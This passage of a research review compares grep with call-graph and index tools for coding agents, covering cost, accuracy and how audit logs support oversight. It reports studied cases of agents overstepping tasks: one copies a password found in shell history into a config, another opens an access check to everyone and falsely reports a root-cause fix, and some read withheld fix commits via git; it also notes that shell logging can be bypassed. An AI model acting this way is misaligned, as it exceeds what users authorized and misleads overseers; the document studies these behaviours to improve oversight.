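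| Codex (grep) | GPT-5.1-codex | 83.2% | *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* |

With Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, the graph-based agent LocAgent had the higher score. Its score was 14 points lower with GPT-5.1-codex, a model more than a year newer, which suggests that the two were a poor match. The agents may also have done different amounts of work, since Codex averaged 35 tool calls per task, while LocAgent averaged seven rounds with Claude 3.5.

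LocAgent also combines graph search with keyword search. Chen and colleagues removed its tools one at a time, using a small model they had trained for the task, and measured how often the top ten guesses included every relevant function. The full agent scored 71.5%. Removing graph traversal lowered the score to 66.1%, while removing keyword search instead lowered it to 53.3%. Keyword search mattered more in this test, even though the agent was designed around a graph.

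The comparison is strong evidence that a good agent with a shell doesn't need a call graph to find code. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the graph or measure whether an overseer could follow Codex's 35 calls more easily than LocAgent's shorter search. Codex sometimes stopped at a function call and never reached the private function that needed fixing. Adding call-graph facts to the source files as comments made Codex slightly more accurate.

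### Agents often ignore the extra tool

The same researchers first offered the call graph as an optional tool in their 20-task pilot, before settling on comments. The agent preferred grep, so they concluded that structural information should appear in the code itself, where the agent doesn't have to decide to ask for it.

CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes similar behavior with a different kind of index. CNCF is the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. Some agents had both a similarity index and a full copy of the code. In early experiments, these agents skipped the index when the bug report named specific files, so the tester had to instruct them to query it first.

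Skipping the index is sensible when the report already gives the location. Agents may also skip it out of habit, since models are trained on a great deal of grep and little of any particular query tool. If agents skip caller queries because they don't need them, little is lost, but if they do so out of habit, they may be missing callers that a query would have found. Hu and colleagues found that agents rarely queried callers even when told to prefer the index, which fits either explanation.

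### Is grep all you need?

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most striking results in favor of grep, but for memory of conversations, not code. Agents answered 116 questions about long chat histories using either grep or vector search. When the search results went straight into the model's context, grep was more accurate in all ten combinations of model and harness, by margins ranging from under 2 points to 23.

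The questions favored grep because many answers were dates, counts or preferences that appeared word for word in the chats. Sen and colleagues say results may differ for code. They also didn't test anything like a call graph, so the study is evidence about the choice between grep and similarity search that Cherny and Pash described.

The harness seemed to matter about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in the researchers' own harness and 76.7% in Claude Code. That gap may not be reliable, because in a second experiment the model scored 94.0% with grep in Claude Code, on what appears to be the same setup. In Codex, GPT-5.4 with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the harness saved results to a file that the model had to open. This result is more useful here because it shows that the same search can succeed or fail depending on how its results reach the model.

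### Using both

Agents can combine text search with structured queries. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* proposes keeping text search and using graph queries as a fallback. Liu and colleagues found that when a model wrote new functions for existing projects, removing either dependency following or similarity search lowered performance by around 15%.

Combining tools would help an overseer mainly because each tool can expose the other's mistakes. In the `charge()` example, the agent could ask for callers, get three functions, and then search for "charge" in the files the call graph doesn't cover. The search would find the line `on_renewal: charge`, a possible fourth route. The log would then contain a short list of callers and a check on that list, but also an extra search and some irrelevant matches. A harness could run both searches automatically, so the agent wouldn't have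 to remember the check.

A structured tool could also return its best guesses instead of an empty list. Bhuiyan and colleagues trained a model to rank the possible targets of JavaScript calls that static analysis couldn't resolve. The model ranked the right function first in 42% of cases and in the top five in 72%. If the tool labeled its guesses, an overseer would know which call targets to check.

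## What the audit trail records under each kind of tool

The arguments for structured queries and for text search both assume that an overseer can see the agent's searches. On the third view, this access matters more than the choice of tool, because an overseer with a full record, and a harness that blocks what the agent shouldn't do, can oversee the agent adequately with either kind of search. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts from a similar premise. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence, so a search tool affects monitorability only if it changes that evidence.

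Permissions and other harness features seem to matter a great deal. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that the same model overstepped its task in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another. The claim about records needs a closer look, because the two kinds of search leave different evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts incident investigation as part of oversight, so an audit trail also has to help investigators answer questions that nobody anticipated when it was recorded.

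### Reading the two logs

In the `charge()` example, an overseer can learn the following from the two logs.

| What the overseer wants to know | Log with text search | Log with a caller query |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent ask? | Which lines contain "charge" | Which functions call `billing.payment.charge` |
| What answer did it get? | 40 lines from 16 files | Three functions in three files |
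| Which files did it open? | `billing/payment.py`, the three callers' files and `devices/power.py` | `billing/payment.py` and the three callers' files |
| What did it ignore? | 11 files that matched but stayed closed | Nothing on the list |

The caller query shows what the agent was looking for, while a search for the pattern `charge` could have been meant to find callers, the definition or a help page.

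Some grep patterns show an agent's aim about as clearly as a structured query could. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, the user asked an agent to deploy a service to a staging server. The agent ran grep for `DB_PASSWORD` in `.bash_history`, a file of commands typed earlier, then copied the password into a configuration file and deployed the service.

The bottom row of the table makes the caller query look better than it is. A call graph misses the settings line `on_renewal: charge`, so the log of a caller query would contain no sign of it. Grep's output would include the line, and an investigator could later establish that the agent had received it and done nothing about it. So although a caller query leaves better evidence of what the agent was looking for, text search leaves better evidence of what it overlooked.

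Neither log records why the agent asked. An agent might look up the callers of `charge()` because it plans to update them, wants to delete the function or is looking for an example of error handling to copy. The model's written reasoning may explain this, and monitoring models may review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes records of actions more important.

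An agent's own account can also be wrong. In another of Qu and colleagues' experiments, the user asked the agent to fix a test that was failing with the message "unauthorized". The agent rewrote the access check so that it let everyone through, left a comment where the real check should have been, and reported that it had found and fixed the root cause. An overseer would have had to read the edit to find this out.

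### Files the tool listed and files the agent chose

An overseer who wants to know where an agent went in a codebase has to decide what counts as visiting a file. Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Code Isn't Memory*, which tests SuperCoder, a coding agent with an optional code index. The index adds the tools `codebase_search`, which returns a ranked list of pieces of code, and `codebase_graph`, which returns a function's callers and callees. The researchers wanted to score how early each run reached a file that the real fix had changed. They argued that results from the index only point to files, and that the agent still has to choose to search, read or edit one of them.

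Their extraction program therefore produces two lists of the files an agent reached, called View A and View B. It works like this:

1. Treat the arguments of each tool call and the result of that call as separate events, and use the call's ID to keep track of where each path came from.
2. Extract every file path that appears in each event.
3. For View A, add all of these paths to the list.
4. For View B, add them too, but skip any path that appears in a result from `codebase_search` or `codebase_graph`.

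A path that View B skips can still be added to the list later, for example when the agent opens the file. Both views count paths in the agent's own queries to the index, because the agent wrote them.

Suppose an agent working on `charge()` asks for its callers, gets all three, and opens only two of their files. The two views below apply if the rule treats `callers_of` like SuperCoder's index tools.

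| Step | Added to View A | Added to View B |
|---|---|---|
| Read `billing/payment.py` | `billing/payment.py` | `billing/payment.py` |
| Query returns three callers | `shop/checkout.py`, `subscriptions/renewal.py`, `invoices/settle.py` | Nothing |
| Open `shop/checkout.py` | Nothing new | `shop/checkout.py` |
| Open `subscriptions/renewal.py` | Nothing new | `subscriptions/renewal.py` |
| Edit `charge()` | Nothing new | Nothing new |
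| Total | 4 files | 3 files |

In View A, the agent appears to have covered every caller, but View B shows that it never reached `invoices/settle.py`. A reviewer would benefit from having both views, because comparing them reveals that the agent knew about this caller and skipped it.

View A is also the safer count for some purposes. `codebase_search` returns snippets of code along with the paths, so an agent may have read part of a file without opening it. If a snippet contained a password, an investigator relying on View B would wrongly conclude that the agent had never seen it.

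View B, though, skips results from the index but keeps results from grep. Bhola and colleagues reason that an agent that greps for a file has gone looking for it, whereas the index merely shows it one. That reasoning holds for a narrow search but not for `grep -rn "charge" .`, which searches the whole project. In the original `charge()` example, View B would count 16 files as reached in the text-search run and four in the caller-query run. The agents opened five and four, respectively.

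The same asymmetry could affect the researchers' localization scores, which rose from 44.3% to 84.5% when they turned the index on. A run scores if the real fix changed one of the first five files on its list. A broad grep can fill those five places with irrelevant files, while the results of an index query take up none of them. But grep can also earn credit for a file the agent never opened, so the bias could go either way.

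A stricter rule would be better for oversight. It would count a file as opened only if its path is in the arguments of a read or edit, and would list separately the files that any search returned. This treats both kinds of tool alike. The harness would need to log arguments and results separately and link them by ID, whichever search tool the agent uses.

Checking an agent's run also requires access to its log. Bhola and colleagues released their extraction program and the scores under both views, but withheld the traces of individual runs because they contain licensed source code and details of the harness. Outsiders can compare the two sets of scores, but they can't check what the agent did in any one run.

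### What a shell hides

Even the stricter rule works only if the agent opens files through tools that name them. SuperCoder kept its shell, grep, git and file-reading tools when the index was on. This arrangement is common because coding agents need a shell to run tests, but it means the structured tool's entries cover only part of what the agent read.

A single shell command can read a lot of code without naming any of it:

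```
grep -rl charge . | xargs cat
```

This command prints the full contents of every file that contains "charge". In the shop's code, it would put 16 files into the model's context. The command contains no file names, and neither does its output unless the files mention each other, so an extraction program that looks for paths would record nothing.

Scripts are even harder to follow. If the agent runs `python report.py` and that script loads a file of customer records, the log contains the script's name and whatever it prints. The overseer has to read the script to find out which file it opened.

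Bhola and colleagues removed the commits containing the correct fixes from each project's history so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. When they later audited 386 saved traces, they found five runs in which the agent had used `git show` to display an older commit that touched one of the files it needed to change, and they excluded all five. One was a run with the index, two were runs of the same agent without it, and two were runs of OpenCode, an agent that relies on text search.

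The numbers are too small to show which kind of agent does this more, but the case supports the third view fairly well. The agent had a structured tool and still read the history another way. The researchers could find the problem afterwards only because they had kept the full text of the shell commands, which a log of index queries alone would not have included.

### Recording on two channels

Qu and colleagues built a fuller record for a benchmark that gives agents harmless tasks and checks whether they do more than the user authorized. They recorded each run in two ways because the benchmark can't score actions that are missing from the record.

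The first channel is a shim, a small program that stands in for a shell command. When a user or agent types `rm`, the shell searches a list of folders, called the PATH, for a program with that name. The researchers put their own versions of 31 commands where the shell would find them first. Some of these commands can change things, such as `rm`, `mv` and `git`, and others only read, such as `cat`, `grep` and `find`. Each use adds a log entry with the time, the command, its arguments, the working folder and a severity rating.

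A shim can't record everything, because many agents have built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files that never go through the shell. The second channel is therefore the agent's event stream, the harness's running log of messages and tool calls. An adapter of about 100 lines of Python converts each agent's format into the same kind of entry the shim produces. The result is one log with a common vocabulary of 55 action types, such as `read_file`, `delete_file` and `git_push`.

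They also take a snapshot of the files before and after each run. Each snapshot contains a SHA-256 hash of every file, a short code that changes if the contents do, so comparing the two snapshots shows which files the agent added, deleted or altered. They keep a full copy of the final folder so they can search its contents later.

The record helps oversight because nobody has to know beforehand what to check for. Qu and colleagues can write a new rule, such as "the agent must not read `.bash_history`", and apply it to old runs without repeating them.

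Shims would still miss some reads. A shim catches a command only if the shell looks it up by name, so an agent can bypass it by typing `/bin/cat` instead of `cat`. A Python script that opens a file directly doesn't use `cat`. The event stream records that the agent ran the script, but snapshots don't show the read, because reading a file doesn't change it. Snapshots therefore make the record of changes much more reliable than the record of reads, and exploration consists almost entirely of reads. To catch reads made by scripts, a harness would have to log file access at the operating system level.

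The researchers acknowledge other gaps. An agent might write to a remote service that the recorder doesn't monitor, or announce a forbidden action without carrying it out. They suggest listing in advance every place a task could affect and confirming that the recorder covers them all.

People also checked the benchmark's automatic verdicts on 50 runs. The rules had flagged 25 of these as overstepping, including all 19 that people judged to be so. This is not good evidence that the record was complete, because the reviewers worked from the start of the prompt, the rules' verdict and a list of the rules that the run had broken, so they could not have noticed an action that the recorder had missed.

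A structured query tool would need some extra work to fit this scheme. The adapter for Claude Code has entries for 13 built-in tools, but none for a tool like `callers_of`. The vocabulary has six action types for reading files, including `grep` and `find_file`, but none for querying code relations. If someone mapped `callers_of` to `grep`, the common log would lose the information that makes a caller query easier to interpret, though the raw event stream would still have it.

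### Adding structure afterwards

If the problem with text search is its messy logs, one remedy is to clean up the logs without changing the agent. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents a tool that turns an agent's log into a diagram. The tool first parses each shell command, splitting up chains of commands, and puts the results in the same format as the agent's other tool calls. It then labels each action as localization, patching, validation or general, based on its apparent purpose in context. For example, running the tests counts as localization before any edit and as validation after one.

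Finally, the tool merges repeated actions into a single node and draws arrows between nodes in the order the agent visited them. If an agent runs the same search five times, the diagram has one node with several arrows leading back to it. Clicking a node shows the original reasoning, command and output, and a side panel lists which files the agent viewed or edited, and when. Across 3,973 runs of two agents, the logs averaged 35,664 lines and the diagrams about 35 nodes.

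Jyu and colleagues also tested whether people could use Graphectory Viewer, and such tests are rare in this field. Five participants had ten minutes to answer five questions about a set of 25 runs using a command-line viewer, then ten minutes to answer the same questions about a different set using Graphectory Viewer's diagrams. Together, they got 2 of 25 answers right with the command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with the diagrams.

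This is some of the most direct evidence available on whether people can follow an agent's log, but it is weak. The study tested different displays of the log and didn't change how the agent searches. It had only five participants, and they all used the command-line viewer first, so they had practiced by the time they saw the diagrams. The questions also suited the tool. For instance, participants had to find a run with a command repeated at least 20 times, or one with an output longer than 20,000 characters. A reviewer of the `charge()` fix needs to know whether the agent checked every caller, and nobody asked the participants anything like that.

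A tool of this kind can recover the order of events, the loops and the files named in commands, but not information missing from the log, such as the name of a file that a script opened. It also can't recover the agent's intentions, because it labels actions using rules about what they usually mean. If an agent edits one file and then runs the tests to track down a second bug, the rule described above would label the test run as validation. In the text-search run, the rules could label the search for "charge" as localization, but that label wouldn't show that the agent was looking for callers.

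An overseer could get much of that back by using a structured tool to find the callers of `charge()` in a copy of the code from before the edit, then comparing the results with the files the agent opened. In the text-search run, this would show that the agent opened all three callers' files and that `devices/power.py` contains no callers. The check works even if the agent had no structured tool. If it did have one, the overseer could use a different analyzer, which might catch a caller that the agent's tool missed, although both could miss the same callers.

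This seems like the best argument for the third view, since it separates the structure that helps an overseer from the structure that helps an agent. But it requires a snapshot and a reliable list of opened files. Because it comes after the fact, it is also more useful for reviewing a finished change than for stopping an agent mid-run.

### Asking the agent for its map

Another option is to have the agent write down what it thinks it has learned. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tests this on generated Python projects of 27 to 30 files. The agent gets 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a term. After every three actions, the harness interrupts the agent and prompts it for a map of the code in a fixed format. The map lists each component, whether the agent has observed it or only inferred it, what it connects to, and how confident the agent is. It also lists unexplored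 areas.

A record of what the agent left unexplored would be valuable to an overseer, because neither a search pattern nor a caller query produces one. If the agent had written "unexplored: `invoices/`" before editing `charge()`, the reviewer would have known to look there.

Unfortunately, the maps turned out to be unreliable records of what the agents had seen. These are averages for the final maps across three projects:

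| Model | Stated links that were correct | Real links that the model stated | Files opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78% | 60% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 50% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 14% | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 8% | 12 |

An agent that opens only half of the files can't find every link. But a simple program that opened 13 files at random and copied out their imports found 37% of the links, far more than either Gemini model in the table. Those two models must have left out many links in the files they had opened. Gemini 2.5 Pro once dropped 12 correct links between one map and the next, and Gemini 3 Flash tended to list only the components it had looked at recently. If a file is missing from a map like this, the overseer can't conclude that the agent never read it.

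Asking for a map also changes what the agent does. When GPT-5.3-Codex could see its earlier maps, its score for finding links was about 14 points higher than when nobody asked for maps until the end. When the harness collected the maps but removed them from the model's context, the score was about 7 points lower than with no interruptions. On one project, a more detailed request for a map apparently led the agent to notice gaps in its map and open four more files. An overseer might welcome that, but it means the maps are part of how the agent works as well as a report on its work.

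Sapunov describes the results as preliminary. Each model ran once per project, all the projects followed one design, and newer models may keep better maps. Even so, a stated map would be most useful alongside a log of the agent's actions. A harness could automatically check that every component marked as observed was in a file the agent had opened, and flag any that weren't.

### What logging standards ask for

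All of these methods need a detailed log, which many organizations may not keep. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for the records that software sends to monitoring systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development, set out what a program should record when a model calls a tool or retrieves documents.

| Information | Status in the standard |
|---|---|
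| Name of the tool | Recommended |
| ID of the tool call | Recommended if available |
| Arguments of the call | Opt-in |
| Result of the call | Opt-in |
| Text of a retrieval query | Opt-in |
| List of documents retrieved | Opt-in |
| The model's instructions, inputs and outputs | Opt-in |

Leaving so much out is sensible because prompts and results take up a lot of storage and may contain private information, and regulations may restrict who can see them. For production systems where this is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and recording only a reference to it.

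With the default settings, an overseer of the `charge()` fix would learn very little from either run. The text-search log would show that the agent read a file, used the shell, read four more files and made an edit, but not the search pattern or any file names. The caller-query log would have the same gaps, but its second entry would be `callers_of` instead of `shell`. The structured tool therefore has an advantage in a minimal log, because its name shows what kind of question the agent asked, though not which function it asked about.

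Turning on argument logging would make the biggest difference for the least storage. The log would then contain the search pattern or function name and the path of each file the agent opened by name. An organization that kept the arguments but not the results could rerun either search later if it also had a copy of the code from that moment. To reproduce the caller query's answer, it would also need the same version of the analysis tool and an index in the same state as the agent's.

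## Do structured queries make exploration shorter and cheaper?

A complete log helps little if an overseer has no time to read it, so a tool that shortened exploration would make oversight easier as well as save money. According to *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, makers of structured query tools often promise savings but hardly ever measure them. Researchers published several measurements in 2026, with conflicting results.

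"Shorter" can mean fewer turns or fewer tokens. A turn is one request to the model plus any tool calls the model makes in reply. An exploration with fewer turns can still use more tokens, because one tool call may return three lines and another a thousand. Cost depends mainly on the number of tokens and the model's price for them. The harness resends the history on every turn, so a long tool result also adds to the cost of each later turn, usually at a discounted price.

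### Fewer turns at about the same cost

Bhola and colleagues ran a well-controlled test of whether an index shortens an agent's work. Their agent, SuperCoder, attempted 91 Go, Java and Python tasks from SWE-PolyBench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real code changes. It attempted each task three times with its code index and three times without. Turning the index off removed `codebase_search` and `codebase_graph` but left everything else the same, including grep and the model, Claude Opus 4.7. OpenCode, the agent that relies on text search, attempted the same tasks with the same model.

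| Average result | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Tokens per run | 10,100 | 11,100 | 14,000 |
| Minutes per run | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Cost per run | $1.15 | $1.19 | $1.32 |
| First five files included one that needed changing | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

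With the index, SuperCoder took 22% fewer turns and solved about eight percentage points more tasks, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The 4-cent difference in cost per run could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). The drop in tokens is significant on its own (p = 0.027), but wouldn't be after a standard correction for the ten such tests the researchers ran. The index lowered the cost per solved task mainly because the agent solved more tasks.

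Fewer turns saved little money because each turn cost about 4.1 cents with the index and 3.3 cents without it, perhaps because the snippets that `codebase_search` returns are longer than grep's matching lines. These figures cover only calls to the language model, so they don't show whether the index is worth its upkeep. Bhola and colleagues describe such indexes as expensive to build and operate.

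### How much of the gain came from structure

The index combines similarity search, text search and a call graph. The researchers switched all three on and off together, so we can't tell from the results how much the call graph contributed. The gain might have come mostly from similarity search. The researchers also work for SuperAGI, which makes SuperCoder, though they released their scoring program and results.

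OpenCode's results suggest that part of the gain came from a weak starting point. Without the index, SuperCoder found a relevant file early in only 44.3% of runs, while OpenCode did so in 75.3% with the same model and no index. SuperCoder with the index led OpenCode in localization (p = 0.080) and solved tasks (p = 0.087), but neither lead was significant. Its first five files included 61.1% of the files that needed changing, compared with 60.1% for OpenCode. This measure of thoroughness would matter more to a reviewer who wants to know whether the agent covered every affected file.

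The evidence for a difference in turns is stronger. OpenCode took 36.0 turns, almost the same as SuperCoder without the index. SuperCoder with the index took fewer turns than OpenCode, and the difference was highly significant. The two agents differ in other ways, but a weak text-search baseline can't fully explain the shorter runs.

Bhola and colleagues suggest that an index is most worthwhile for changes that span several files. Their localization scores fit this, because the index helped most (91.3% against 44.9%) on tasks that changed three or more files. But it raised the share of tasks solved most for one-file changes, by 11 points, compared with 5 points for two-file changes and 6 points for larger ones. These groups are small, and the researchers treat the breakdown as exploratory.

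### An index that raised costs

Hu and colleagues got a much less favorable result when they added CodeGraph to four combinations of agent and model. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Mini-SWE-Agent with each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.5 Plus. Each combination worked on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, and 100 from SWE-bench Pro. The comparison leaves out 13 Pro tasks on which CodeGraph couldn't run.

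Costs vary from run to run even when nothing changes, so Hu and colleagues ran every agent three times without CodeGraph to measure this variation. They called a cost change robust if a repeat of the experiment would have at least a 95% chance of showing a change in the same direction. By that standard, CodeGraph raised costs in four of the eight settings, by 8.39% to 28.14%, and lowered them in none. It made little difference to the share of tasks solved, except for a gain of about five percentage points for Qwen on Verified.

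| Agent and model | Benchmark | Other searches and reads | All tool calls | Tokens | Robust cost rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet | Verified | −54% | −27% | −2% | None |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | Pro | −54% | −31% | 0% | 12% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet | Verified | −34% | −8% | 0% | None |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet | Pro | −24% | −6% | 0% | None |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax | Verified | −3% | +13% | +29% | 28% |
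| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax | Pro | +3% | +8% | +9% | 8% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen | Verified | −23% | −4% | −1% | None |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen | Pro | −3% | +6% | +13% | 13% |

In three of the four settings where costs rose (MiniMax on both benchmarks and Qwen on Pro), the agent made about six CodeGraph queries per task but barely reduced its usual searching and reading.

In the other five settings, the agent replaced much of its ordinary reading with CodeGraph queries, but their long answers offset most of the reduction in tokens. A CodeGraph query in Claude Code returned about 5,200 tokens on average, while the agent's other searches and reads averaged 313 on Verified and 643 on Pro. The agent made about a quarter to a third fewer tool calls but still processed nearly the same number of tokens.

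Claude Code's costs also rose because CodeGraph shifted work to a more expensive model. Claude Code normally hands some exploration to subagents that run on Claude Haiku 4.5. These subagents made 4.8 model calls per task on Verified and 11.0 on Pro without CodeGraph, but none with it. The main agent did that exploration itself using Sonnet, whose tokens cost three times as much. The cost rose by 12% on Pro and 8% on Verified, although the Verified increase was within the normal variation between runs.

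Agents often retrieve code they have already seen. Hu and colleagues had hoped CodeGraph would fix this, and it reduced Claude Code's repeated retrieval by at least 75%. But in an earlier set of tasks, repeated retrieval had accounted for only about 5% of Claude Code's costs, so there was little to save. An extra tool also adds a small fixed cost. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that the descriptions of MCP tools take up space in every prompt, whether or not the agent uses the tools.

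### What the agents asked for

Agents used CodeGraph mainly to read code. The ranges below cover both benchmarks and, for Mini-SWE-Agent, all three models.

| Request | Share of Claude Code's queries | Share of Mini-SWE-Agent's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of a function or class | 81.5–98.9% | 54.2–74.0% |
| Location of a function or class | 0.5–8.0% | 17.0–36.5% |
| Callers | 0.6–1.6% | 3.2–6.3% |
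| Functions it calls | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| Effects of a change | 0% | 0–2.6% |
| List of files | 0.1–9.0% | 1.0–14.8% |

On Verified, Claude Code asked for a function's callers only about once every 80 tasks, so caller queries can't explain the higher costs.

Claude Code may have received lists of callers more often than these figures suggest. Its tool for reading source, `codegraph_explore`, adds the callers and dependencies of every match to its output. The equivalent command in Mini-SWE-Agent returns only the source, and its output was about a fifth as long. Claude Code's log would show an overseer that the agent had received a list of callers, but not whether it had called the tool to get that list or only to read a function.

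### Tasks that depend on structure

Fixing a bug may not require many questions about code structure, but Vogel and colleagues tested their index, Codebase-Memory, on a set of questions that were often about structure. The questions fell into 12 categories, such as tracing calls or finding hubs (the functions with the most links). The researchers asked them about 31 real projects, each in a different programming language. One agent had the index, and the other searched and read files. Both used Claude Opus 4.6.

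| Average per question | Agent with index | Agent with text search |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of answer, from 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Tool calls | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Tokens | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |

This is by far the largest token saving in any of these studies, but the answers were worse. The agent with text search had the higher average score, even though *Codebase-Memory*'s first author graded all the answers and the researchers built the benchmark around the kinds of question their tools handle. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* argues that token savings should count only when success is equal, because an agent can save tokens by failing sooner.

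The index did best when its links contained the answer. It matched or beat text search in 19 of the 31 languages at finding hubs and ranking callers. Text search was better in ten languages at listing every place that calls a function. On a C project with many macros, which are abbreviations that expand into code before the program is compiled, text search scored 1.00 and the index scored 0.58, because macros don't appear in the syntax tree. For an overseer who wants to know whether an agent found every caller of `charge()`, a short search that misses some callers could be worse than a longer one that finds them all.

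In *RECUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) blanked out the function bodies and imports in one Python file at a time and asked agents to rewrite them using the rest of the project. Callers are useful evidence in this task because the way other files call a missing function helps to show what it should do. The benchmark has 366 such files from 20 recent projects.

The researchers gave Mini-SWE-Agent a toolkit based on a graph of the project. The toolkit's main tool, which the agent is advised to use first, returns an overview of related classes, neighboring files, any similar files and the code that calls the missing functions. With GPT-5 Mini, the agent's rewritten file passed every test in 38.8% of cases, up from 31.2% without the toolkit. The cost stayed at about 12 cents per file, and the number of turns fell slightly, from 21.4 to 20.3. In a version of the benchmark with larger projects,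 the cost fell by 17% and the number of turns by 23%, from 25.7 to 19.8.

Seeing callers probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The toolkit also includes a syntax checker, which the agent has to run before it finishes, and that could raise the pass rate by itself. Before building the toolkit, Hong and colleagues checked whether agents did better when they looked at more of the relevant callers. For both models they examined, the correlation was significant only in the second-hardest quarter of tasks, where it was about 0.4.

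Sepidband and colleagues compared several kinds of task using one agent, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave it one of five maps of the codebase: a syntax tree, a call graph, an import graph, searchable documentation or a hybrid of all four.

| Task | Success without a map | Success with a map | Tokens with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the files behind Linux kernel bugs | 71.7% | 75.7–82.9% | 25–39% fewer |
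| Fix SWE-bench Pro issues | 49.0% | 44.3–50.6% | 17–26% fewer |
| Patch security flaws | 28.9% | 34.3% with the call graph, the best map | Fewer with the call graph |
| Write a test that reproduces a bug | 44.7% | 47.8% with the hybrid, the best map | More with every map |

The maps saved the most tokens when the agent only had to find code. They saved fewer when it also had to write a fix, and they increased token use when the difficult part was writing a good test. Saving tokens didn't make the agent faster, and runs with the maps took longer on the kernel bugs, the security flaws and the tests.

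### Savings without a call graph

One of those five maps, the documentation map, has no structural links. It searches comments and function signatures and ranks the matches, yet it also cut token use on the kernel bugs by at least 25%. All five maps begin each query with a ranked text search and return snippets of source code, so a good part of the saving may come from better text search, and the call graph may add fairly little.

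In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary tools and trained a model to use them better. CodeGrep is a search agent that can only run grep, match file names and read files, with up to eight calls at once. It gives a short list of promising files to a separate coding agent, OpenHands, which then works on the task as usual. The researchers tested this on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a fairly small Qwen model for OpenHands.

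With CodeGrep's list, OpenHands solved 27.0% of tasks, compared with 25.8% without it. On the tasks it solved, it used 15% fewer turns and 19% fewer tokens with the list. Those averages cover slightly different sets of tasks, so the 96 tasks it solved both with and without the list give a better comparison. On those, it used 9% fewer turns and 15% fewer tokens with the list. These figures appear to cover only OpenHands. CodeGrep's own search took another 2.3 turns on average in a separate test, which would cancel out most of the reduction in turns.

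The size of the saving depended on how many of the suggested files were relevant.

| Source of the file list | Suggested files that were relevant | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25, a standard text-ranking formula | 37.5% | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina, a similarity search model | 44.5% | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 67.7% | 27.0% | 514,000 |

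OpenHands became less efficient with the BM25 list because it had to read and reject irrelevant files. The same could happen with a caller query if many of the links in its call graph are false. Three search methods are too few to say exactly where a list starts to help, and a stronger agent might recover from bad suggestions more easily.

In one Django task, OpenHands without CodeGrep's list used 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens and never produced a fix. It searched for `oauth2`, a word from the bug report that doesn't appear in Django's code. With the list, which included the right file, it fixed the bug in 15 actions and 307,000 tokens. It still ran grep within that file to find the class it needed.

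Hu and colleagues also cut costs in an even simpler way, by adding seven general rules to the agent's instructions. Under these rules, the agent should state a specific hypothesis before retrieving code, reuse what it has already read and justify reading anything again. In six of the eight settings where they had tested CodeGraph, the rules produced robust savings of 7.88% to 41.73%. The only robust drop in success was 1.5 points, for Claude Code on Verified. The rules also covered repeated tests and scripts, so not all of the savings came from exploration.

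These rules could help an overseer more than a shorter run would, because an agent that follows them writes down what it expects to find before it searches. Grep patterns and caller queries don't record that expectation. Hu and colleagues measured how the rules affected cost and success, but not whether the written expectations were accurate or useful to a reader.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks, as Sepidband and colleagues' results show. How well the agent can search text also matters, and that depends on the model, the harness and the code.

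*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* tested three models on six bug reports for a small Python library. Each model had to name the files that needed changing, using either grep or a language server. With the language server, Haiku 4.5 used 26% fewer tokens, but Opus 4.8 used 6% more and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Haiku had the most room for savings because it used about 12,000 tokens per task with grep, while the other two used fewer than 1,000. Six tasks are too few to trust the exact figures, but the results suggest that the savings Sepidband and colleagues found, also with Haiku 4.5, may not carry over to stronger models.

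A strong model can still benefit from an index if its harness makes text search difficult. Opus 4.7 was poor at finding files in SuperCoder without an index, and took fewer turns when it had one.

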